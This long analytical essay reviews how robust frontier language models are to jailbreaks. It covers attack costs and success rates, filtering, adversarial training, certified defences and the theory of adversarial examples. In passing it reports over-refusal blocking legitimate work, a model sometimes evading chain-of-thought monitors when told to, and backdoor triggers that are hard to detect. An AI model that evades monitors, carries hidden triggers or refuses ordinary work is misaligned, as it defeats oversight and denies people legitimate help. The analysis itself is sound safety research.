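The $14,200 figure may also be too high, because it probably assumes that the attacker runs all 103 tests on every candidate. Under the formula, that attacker pays about thirteen times as much for each failure as one who first tries eight requests on each candidate, yet Timm and colleagues report $14,200 for both. They also report it for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, although the formula uses each model's own prices.

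If so, the lower bound on the cost to an attacker who uses the cheap first stage would be about $1,100. The same method gives $102 to $581 for the domains where Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke, so the proven gap would be much smaller than the hundredfold difference FAR.AI reports, though the real gap could be larger.

### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI fixed all 1,500 attacks in advance, which corresponds to the attacker moving first in the game that Gilmer and colleagues described. Timm and colleagues left out methods that use the target's replies to improve the next attempt because they were too expensive to run on so many requests. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

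The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 leading systems, uses adaptive attacks. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The effort needed to break a model varied widely, both between models and between types of request. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on AISI's jailbreaking team, described a single model that took about five hours to break on biological requests but only about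 ten minutes on other harmful ones. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it clearly depends on the attackers' skill.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so automated black-box search has also beaten safeguards that rely on filters. In the interview, Gleave estimated that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These models had withstood FAR.AI's fixed attacks, but not every attacker.

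Results on newer models show the same pattern. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models, and reuses attacks from them in its own tests. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. For chemical weapons, the rates are 1.4% and 5.7%.

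In the company's November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest. At 0.3% per try, a thousand independent tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Success rates also varied between people and between requests. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average, so almost all of them would have succeeded if they had made similar numbers of attempts and each message had had a 2.8% chance. Some people were probably much more skilled or persistent than others.

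The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each gave investigators a feasible plan in under 12 hours, two for a bomb and two for an attack on the electrical grid. The tests took place before Claude Fable 5 came out, so they aren't evidence about that model. But getting one plan for one attack is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, and it may be all an attacker needs.

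Developers can also change a hosted model's safeguards at any time, so a test result describes the system only as it was when tested. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 about two weeks after the model returned from a withdrawal. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes that withdrawal to a cybersecurity jailbreak that has since been addressed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers keep adjusting the safeguards.

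### What made some models harder to break

Capability only weakly predicted how well models resisted attacks in a contest UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, although many people had expected more intelligent models to be harder to jailbreak. Models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, found something similar in July. The latest flagship models had average performance between about 38% and 53%, while their security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 down to 16 for Grok 4.3.

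UK AISI and Davies attribute the improvement mainly to the effort companies put into defences, including filters. Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers, filters it trains from written rules, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers of defence with ChatGPT Agent that July. FAR.AI measured how often the companies' systems blocked plain harmful requests before the model could reply. The figures below average FAR.AI's two sets of requests.

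| Type of request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88% |

All four models had heavy filtering in biology, and random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them there. It did find universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in every other domain, where they had little or no filtering. In chemistry, 39% of plain requests to Grok 4.5 were blocked, but a universal jailbreak still cost only an estimated $102. This suggests that filters help a great deal if they cover a domain thoroughly.

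GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no request filtering in chemistry and little in explosives, yet it withstood every attack there too. Its protection in those domains must have come from a defence these figures don't count, such as refusal training or a check on the reply.

Extra reasoning is another possible defence. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model has more chances to detect a trick and a separate monitor has more text to check. They didn't run the full set of attacks at different levels of reasoning, so their results can't show how much reasoning contributes.

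Gleave considers chain-of-thought monitoring the best single layer of defence. He says FAR.AI can usually jailbreak the model but has trouble keeping the harmful plan out of the model's chain of thought, where a monitor can catch it.

That advantage may not last. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In these tests, OpenAI instructed the model to hide its plans, whereas a jailbreak would have to make it both hide its plans and help the attacker.

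Stronger safeguards can also block legitimate work. Gleave says that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classified the question as biology and switched him to a less capable model. The Next Web reports a more serious case, in which Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A filter that blocks everything will block 100% of harmful requests, so the block rate means little without a count of the harmless requests also blocked.

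SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, but its overview gives no figures.

This trade-off is harder in some domains than in others. Biology has fairly clear categories of dangerous knowledge, and a company can refuse a wide range of questions there without losing much business. Gleave doubts this can work for cybersecurity, because writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, is much like writing an operating system driver, and coding brings in much of the companies' revenue. Defenders also need help analyzing attacks. Gleave says that when OpenAI investigated how one of its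 agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it had to use an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) because the closed ones refused to help.

### Is defence gaining on attack?

Gleave argued for a decade that attackers had the advantage, but now thinks defenders can win in one important case, where someone wants detailed help with a harmful task over many messages. An attack on an image classifier only has to change one output label, but here the jailbroken model has to interpret the request correctly and then keep helping for thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor. This gives defenders many chances to stop the attack.

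Davies was less optimistic in December 2025. His team had seen attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and he thought the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

The evidence so far favours Gleave's view for the most heavily defended domains. Although attack methods kept improving, the time needed to break some models on biological misuse rose from minutes to hours, and Gleave now estimates weeks for the best models. If attack had kept pace with defence, the time would have stayed about the same. But these figures come from different teams using different standards, so they can't give a reliable rate of progress.

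Progress also depends on what a company chooses to defend. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

Weeks of expert time are a serious obstacle for most attackers, but they would be a much smaller one if AI could do the searching. Gleave thinks people still have an advantage over automated search because they recognise tricks that will work on many requests, while a program that improves an attack step by step may find one that works only in a narrow case. He thinks the strongest approach is for a person to find a trick that mostly works and then use automated search to make it reliable.

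Defenders can automate attacks too. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with its own automated attackers and checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could run millions of combinations of known tricks and improve their safeguards with the results. This should favour defenders against attacks that cheap automated search can find, since they can run the search before release. It helps less against a new kind of attack that neither the developer nor its programs have found.

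Progress on closed models has not carried over to open-weight ones. Their users can switch off any filters, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used one short, reusable piece of text. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, attackers with little skill succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak for the model's previous version still worked unchanged.

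An attacker who can't break a well-defended model can therefore switch to an easier target, usually a less capable one. The US standards agency NIST reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an earlier version of the same Chinese model, did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

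## Can surviving every search serve as the definition of a specified model?

As far as anyone knows, no leading model keeps to its policy on every input, though some are much harder to break than others. On the strict view, that means none of them is specified. To put the view exactly, let S be a specification, written as the set of all acceptable pairs of input and output, and let X be the set of inputs that someone might send. A model f meets S on X if

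(x, f(x)) is in S for every x in X.

A single jailbreak refutes this claim, no matter how strange the input looks or how long someone took to find it.

### Where the definition comes from

Software engineers have long judged programs this way. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. The team, at DeepMind, wanted to apply the same standard to neural networks by searching for the inputs on which a network does worst, training networks to be consistent with a specification, and proving that they are consistent with it on all possible inputs.

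One of their examples shows why they weren't satisfied with average performance. An AI agent navigated 3D mazes as well as people did on average, and random sampling almost never produced a maze on which it was likely to fail, but a deliberate search did. The agent kept failing on these mazes even after the researchers removed many of the walls, which left mazes that looked very easy.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) extended this programme to whole AI systems. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a mathematical model of how it affects the world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that bounds the chance of breaking the specification. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Automated black-box search is at level 4, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where the tester knows how much of the space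 of possibilities is still unchecked. Part of their case is that testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, applies the idea to written policies. He describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" with a specification. The model should follow the text exactly where it is clear and otherwise do what ordinary people would find reasonable, even if an adversary supplies part of the input. For high-stakes uses, Barak wants developers to be able to reach any number of "nines" of reliability. Commercial aviation has about seven, with one fatal accident in roughly 16 million flights.

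Barak said in 2025 that nobody knew how to do this for AI. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he reported that more capable models follow their specifications better, but that the improvement hadn't kept up with the rising stakes. He also said that adversarial robustness was still not fully solved.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the definition into a training objective for image classifiers. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on a picture x with the correct label y. Mądry and colleagues instead solve

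min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here δ is a change to the picture, Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over pictures. The inner part finds the most damaging allowed change to each picture, and the outer part finds parameters that keep the damage from those changes small.

This procedure is called adversarial training, and it repeats the following steps:

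1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each one to a random point within the allowed range of changes.
2. Work out which small change to each pixel would increase the loss, and make that change. If the picture has now left the allowed range, move it back to the nearest allowed point. Do this several times.
3. Adjust the network's parameters so that it does better on the altered pictures, using the original labels.

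If the loss is small for every allowed change to a picture, no attack within Δ can make the network misclassify it. But step 2 is a search and might miss the worst change. To check this, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The highest losses it reached were nearly the same each time, so changes with much higher loss probably weren't easy to find, though a few isolated ones could exist.

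Their best networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photos under the strongest attacks they tried. These figures are now out of date, but the limit on the guarantee hasn't changed. Even a network with a perfect score would be robust only to changes in Δ, and someone attacking a chatbot doesn't have to stay within any Δ.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

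Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training without such a limit. Paul Christiano, who proposed the project, had argued for several years that good average behaviour isn't enough for powerful AI, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied such failures using a harmless task. Their system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody was injured. One language model proposed sentences, and a second, the classifier, rejected those that seemed to contain an injury. The researchers counted any injury that got past the classifier as a catastrophe.

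They first trained the classifier on about 166,000 excerpts that people had labelled, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote examples by hand that fooled the classifier. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce many more. In the last, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of injury.

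The researchers also set the classifier to reject any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of describing an injury. This strict threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but it hardly affected the quality of the stories because the system could propose another sentence.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
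| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed to find a failure. It made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where the classifier already missed only about one injury in 1,200. Yet a contractor without any special tool could still find a failure in the final version in less than an hour. The results can differ this much because the test on ordinary stories measures how often failures occur, while the contractors were deliberately searching for them.

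Some of the gain in robustness was probably real. The final classifier caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions, and examples that fooled the final one usually fooled the earlier ones. So training had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. The contractors' later examples were also milder, and often only implied an injury. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found failures with direct, obvious injuries. The filter fell well short of what they had hoped for, which was one that never let through an injury as far as anyone could tell.

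The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and a larger one would do much better. Ziegler and colleagues expected that people would still be able to find failures in larger models, and so far they have been right. The best models now take an expert weeks to break, compared with minutes for the injury filter, but a determined expert can still break them.

### From "never" to "with probability below ε"

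The definition at the start treats f(x) as a single output, but a language model samples its reply at random and normally gives even forbidden replies a tiny probability. Such a model fails the strict definition regardless of what a search finds.

The definition therefore needs a tolerance, ε, for the chance of a violation, v(x):

v(x) ≤ ε for every x in X.

A model that satisfied this condition would be safe in a way that no attack success rate can show. Each try would succeed with probability at most ε, so the probability that any of N tries succeeded would be at most Nε. If ε were one in a billion, a million tries would have at most a 0.1% chance of producing a violation. This bound would hold even if the attacker read every reply and adapted, provided that x stands for the whole conversation so far.

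With a tolerance, a single violation no longer refutes the claim, because it might have been a one-in-a-billion accident. The tester has to resend the same input many times and measure how often it produces a violation. The successful inputs from Best-of-N sampling worked again about 20% of the time, which is far above any tolerance a developer would want. Most jailbreaks that people find will therefore still count against the model.

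*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company might choose ε. A system that answers ten requests a second handles about 315 million a year. If the company can tolerate one bad reply a year, ε has to be around one in a billion.

A standard can also fall between the average and the worst case. A comment on *worst case thinking in ai alignment* notes that engineers who keep websites running track percentiles, such as the response time that 99% of requests stay under. A similar rule for models would require v(x) ≤ ε on all but a tiny share of inputs. That would be sensible protection against accidents, but an attacker would look for the inputs the rule leaves out.

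### What a clean test can show

Developers can't measure v(x) for every input, but they can estimate the average chance of a violation, q = E[v(x)], by testing inputs drawn from some distribution D, such as ordinary user traffic. The 3/n bound for failed searches applies here too, so after a million tests with no violations, a developer can be 95% confident that q is below about 3 in a million.

People can easily infer too much from a clean record. A million miles without a failure is fairly weak evidence that a self-driving car's failure rate is below one in a million miles, although Dalrymple and colleagues say it probably is. A car that averages exactly one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of a clean first million. Showing that q is below one in a billion would take three billion clean tests, which would last more than nine years at ten a second.

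Even a perfect measurement of q would not test the definition, because q is an average and the definition concerns the maximum. Suppose a model always breaks its policy on certain inputs that make up one in a trillion of those in D. Then q is one in a trillion and the model will pass any practical test, but anyone who learns one of these inputs can break the model every time. A dishonest developer could plant such a weakness, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a hidden trigger can be cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know it.

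The distribution can also change after the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and drive more aggressively around them, so a million miles of early driving no longer predict the failure rate. With chatbots, the change is often deliberate, because users share jailbreaks that work.

### What certificates prove

A certificate is a proof that covers a whole set of inputs without trying each one. Kohli and colleagues used a method called interval bound propagation, in which a program starts with a range of allowed values for each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output. If every output in the final range is acceptable, no allowed change to the picture can cause an error. The ranges are wider than they need to be, so the method sometimes fails to certify a safe network, but it never certifies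 an unsafe one.

These calculations get harder as networks grow. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes randomized smoothing as the most scalable alternative. A program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, then no change smaller than

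R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so most of the votes stay the same.

R is usually small. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, each between 0 and 1. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1.73, which is more than the certificate covers. If the attacker changes all values equally, the certificate covers a change of less than 1/255 in each.

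Certificates of this kind also take a lot of computation. To estimate p, the tester has to run the model on tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input, though *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* reports a way to cut this number by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Text needs a different approach, since nobody can add a little noise to a word in quite the same way. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a defence against attacks that add meaningless tokens to a harmful request. A program erases tokens from the end of the input one by one, up to some maximum d, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. It blocks the input if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request,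 so the program blocks the input whenever the filter recognises the original as harmful, whatever the added tokens are.

This is a proof, so testers can work out how strong the guarantee is without running any attacks, by measuring how often the filter recognises plain harmful requests. The filter built on Llama 2 recognised 92% of them, so the method certifiably blocks 92% of the same requests with any added ending of up to 20 tokens. It also let through 97% of safe requests.

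The number of texts the program has to check grows quickly as the attacker gets more freedom over where to add tokens. For an input of 100 tokens with up to 20 added, it has to check 21 texts if the added tokens are all at the end, about 2,000 if they form one block anywhere in the input, and more than 5 × 10^20 if they can be scattered.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies voting to prompts. A program repeatedly keeps a random selection of a prompt's meaningful tokens and classifies what is left, then takes a majority vote over the classifications. An edited token can affect only the selections that include it.

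Suppose a harmful prompt has 50 such tokens, each selection keeps 10, and 95% of selections are classified as harmful. If an attacker edits two tokens, 36% of selections include at least one of them. Even if all of these switch to "safe", 59% of selections are still classified as harmful. With three edits, half of the selections may switch, so a majority for "harmful" is no longer guaranteed. Keeping fewer tokens would limit how much edits can influence the vote, but would also make the prompt harder for the classifier to understand.

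Some guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt. Its certificate assumed that an attack always stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this is rarely true, and the success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a curve fitted to known attacks. The new certificate is more realistic, but it still depends on future attacks following a similar curve, and people wanted certificates so that they wouldn't have to guess about future attacks.

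All of these text defences cover the prompts close to a particular starting prompt. Rewriting a request as a story, translating it or spreading it over ten messages produces a text that shares few tokens with the original. Erasing tokens from the story won't recover the plain request. That is why certificates have had so little effect on open-ended search.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

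Emde and colleagues avoid this problem by putting a limit on the output. Their method is meant for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. It uses a large general model, L, and a small guide model, G, which has learned only from text on the permitted subject and never sees the user's prompt. L proposes a reply y to the prompt x. The system accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y),

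where N is the length of the reply in tokens and k sets how strict the test is. Otherwise L tries again, and after T rejected replies the system declines to answer.

On each try, the system can give the reply y only if L's probability of producing it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The chance that y appears within T tries is therefore at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. If G assigns an extremely low probability to a five-point plan for tax fraud in a conversation about health, no prompt can make the system likely to produce that plan.

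This comes closer to the strict definition than any other result here, but it limits the chance of one particular reply, whereas v(x) is the total chance of all forbidden replies. If a plan for tax fraud can be worded in a trillion ways and each wording has a bound of one in a billion, the bounds add up to 1,000. A probability can't exceed 1, so that total puts no useful limit on v(x). Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list all forbidden replies, and they check the bound on a finite sample of them.

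The guide also has to assess a reply without its context. "Yes" is a likely reply in a conversation about health, so the guide will allow it even when the attacker has asked whether a step in a crime would work. And the method depends on a narrow subject. Emde and colleagues tested it on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. A guide for a general assistant would have to assign fairly high probabilities to chemistry, computer code and crime fiction, so it would rule out much less.

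### The definition needs a judge and a boundary

A proof that a model meets S is only as good as S. Randomized smoothing for models that write text, for example, assumes an "oracle" that correctly labels each output as harmful or harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how anyone would formalise the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

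Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications from 0 to 7. A policy in ordinary language that an AI system interprets is only at level 2, and OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec this way. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of the specialised labour of writing proofs. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of very hard theorems, so this labour is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, but even a perfect prover needs a precise statement to prove.

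Barak proposes to settle unclear cases by asking what a jury of ordinary people would consider reasonable. That could work well for a single dispute, but a jury can't rule on every possible input. A verifier would therefore need a model that imitates the jury, and that model would be wrong on some inputs. Searches tend to find those inputs, because a program that looks for replies that get a certain verdict will find the jury model's mistakes as readily as those of the model being tested.

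The set X must be defined just as carefully. It includes long conversations and images for a chatbot, and every page a stranger might publish for an agent that browses the web. Even then, the input may leave out relevant facts, such as the user's purpose. Barak imagines a biology question that 90% of people ask for a good purpose and 10% for a bad one. If they all type the same words, no rule about pairs of inputs and outputs can allow the answer for some and forbid it for others.

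Using "specified" to mean "survives every search" has a simpler problem. A program with a bug is incorrect, but it still has a specification, and the same is true of a model with a jailbreak. The strict view actually defines robustness, relative to a particular S, X and ε.

### Can an ideal that nobody has reached still be the right target?

Supporters of the strict view can accept most of this and reply that a standard may be worth aiming for even if nobody meets it. Aviation is their best example. Barak notes that it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about 100, and nobody thinks the engineers should have settled for a certain number of crashes at the start. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he also says he believes AI systems can be built to follow the words and intent of their instructions, though he doesn't argue for the claim there.

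Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting where specifications are easy to write. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't produce certain pathogens, and a computer that provably can't be accessed without the right credentials. Machines like these could prevent some of the harm from a jailbroken chatbot, even if nobody proves anything about the chatbot.

Another way to keep the ideal is to estimate the risk instead of proving that there is none. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC, the alignment research centre that Christiano founded, describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to keep training it until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimate would come from analysing the algorithms inside the model, so it could in principle account for failures too rare to show up in tests. ARC presents this as a goal, and the estimate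 would have to stay accurate even as the model is trained to lower it.

The reply is convincing about the strict definition as a target. Attackers choose their inputs, so developers should care about the worst input as well as the average one, and a small bound on v(x) for every x would be very valuable. But the definition makes a poor pass mark. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 both fail it, although Grok 4.5 was far easier to break in FAR.AI's test, so a buyer or regulator can't use it to tell which model is safer. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying aircraft against failure rates that engineers can achieve and check. The strict definition would also be less useful as a target if theory showed that some violations must remain however much effort developers put into removing them.

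## Does the theory of adversarial examples show that some violations must remain?

Since 2018, researchers have proved several theorems that seem to make adversarial examples unavoidable, but most of these assume a model that already makes some errors. They show that almost every input is then close to an error, but they don't show that a model has to make errors at all. Results on how hard a robust model is to find and how large it has to be give a better reason to expect that some violations will remain in practice. Nearly all of this theory is about images, and only part of it carries over to text.

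### Why a few errors put an error near every input

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a very simple task. The inputs are points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. The model has to tell which sphere a point is on. The theorem assumes that the points are spread evenly over each sphere and that the model gets a share μ of those on the inner sphere wrong. It assumes nothing about how the model works or where its errors are. The distance from a typical point to the nearest error is then at most about

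Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d,

where d is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in the previous section. If μ is 1% and d is 10,000, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and √d is 100, so the nearest error is about 0.023 radii away. Two random points on the same sphere are about 1.41 radii apart, which is 60 times as far.

The reason is that a high-dimensional sphere has almost all of its surface near the equator, whichever point we choose as the north pole. Each coordinate of a random point behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√d, or 0.01 in this example, so nearly every point is within 0.03 of the equator. Suppose a model makes all its errors in a cap around the north pole. A cap that contains 1% of the points has to reach down to a height of 0.023, which is very close to the other points. An isoperimetric inequality shows that errors covering the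 same share of the sphere in any other shape would be even closer to the other points on average.

Making the model more accurate helps surprisingly little. With 10,000 dimensions, the formula gives these distances:

| Share of points the model gets wrong | Distance to the nearest error, in radii |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.037 |
| 1 in a million | 0.048 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.060 |

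Gilmer and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks. One network, trained on 500-dimensional data, made no errors on 20 million random test points. A deliberate search still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, much less than the 1.25 between the closest two of 10,000 random points.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument far beyond spheres in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They call a space of inputs concentrated if any region that contains half of the probability is close to almost every point. If a model's errors cover a fixed share of such a space, say 1%, then at least half of all inputs are close to an error. Almost every input is close to that half, so almost every input is within two short steps of an error. The set of lists of n independent symbols is concentrated when distance is the number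 of symbols that differ. An attacker then needs to change only about a constant times √n symbols to reach an error from almost any list. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find these errors in time that grows only polynomially with n.

A theorem by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, doesn't require the model to make any errors. It treats pictures as points in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1, and assumes that no picture in a class has a probability density above some maximum U. Take a class to which the model assigns at most half of the cube. A random picture from that class is either misclassified or within distance r of a point with a different label, with probability at least

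1 − U e^(−2πr²)/(2πr).

With U = 2 and r = 1, this is more than 99.9%, although the diagonal of a 3,072-dimensional cube is about 55. Even a perfect classifier can't avoid this if the classes are spread over much of the cube, because the true boundaries between them then also run close to most points.

Real pictures are much less spread out, which makes U enormous. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a class stays within half of its range, U is at least 2^3072, and the theorem guarantees nothing about changes smaller than about 18. Two random points in the cube are about 23 apart, so a change of size 18 could turn a picture into a different one. Shafahi and colleagues recognise that nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, and they call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how we measure distance.

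High dimension alone doesn't make adversarial examples unavoidable. "Are adversarial examples inevitable?" proves that enlarging pictures of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, doesn't change the limit on how robust any classifier can be when robustness is measured relative to the size of the pictures. In the paper's experiments, digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions were far easier to defend than colour photos with 3,072, which vary much more.

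### How random noise predicts the nearest error

Random search and deliberate search look for the same errors in different ways, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a simple relation between them. Take a picture that the model classifies correctly and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let μ now be the share of these noisy copies that the model gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear model, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is exactly

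−σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and it is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. So if 1% of the noisy copies cross the boundary, the boundary must be 2.33σ away, which is 0.23 when σ = 0.1. The noise as a whole is much larger, because it changes all 3,072 values of a small colour photo, moving the picture by about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. A 1% error rate under random changes of size 5.54 therefore implies that there is an error 24 times closer to the original picture than the noisy copies are.

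Neural networks have curved boundaries, but most of the networks' results were close to this prediction. For example, a network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photo as "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a directed search found one at 0.189. Ford and colleagues also show that, for any boundary, at least half of the noisy copies must be within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This result does not apply to the original picture.

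This is another reason not to rely on a failed random search. If the boundary is flat and noise causes an error only once in a million tries, a step of 4.75σ in the right direction still causes an error every time, and that step is less than a tenth of the length of the noise. To move the nearest error far away, developers would have to remove nearly all errors under noise, which Ford and colleagues found difficult. A network they trained on noisy photos got 99.9% of its noisy training photos right, but only 77.5% of new noisy ones.

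Adversarial training reduced errors on noisy images as well as errors close to the original picture. But it also lowered the network's accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on photos with severe changes in contrast. That is a bad sign for defence against open-ended search, since an attacker who can send anything will use whichever kind of change the training made the network worse at handling. The link between noise and distance also has exceptions. One network for handwritten digits resisted small changes well but got no better at handling noise.

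### Real images leave room for more robustness

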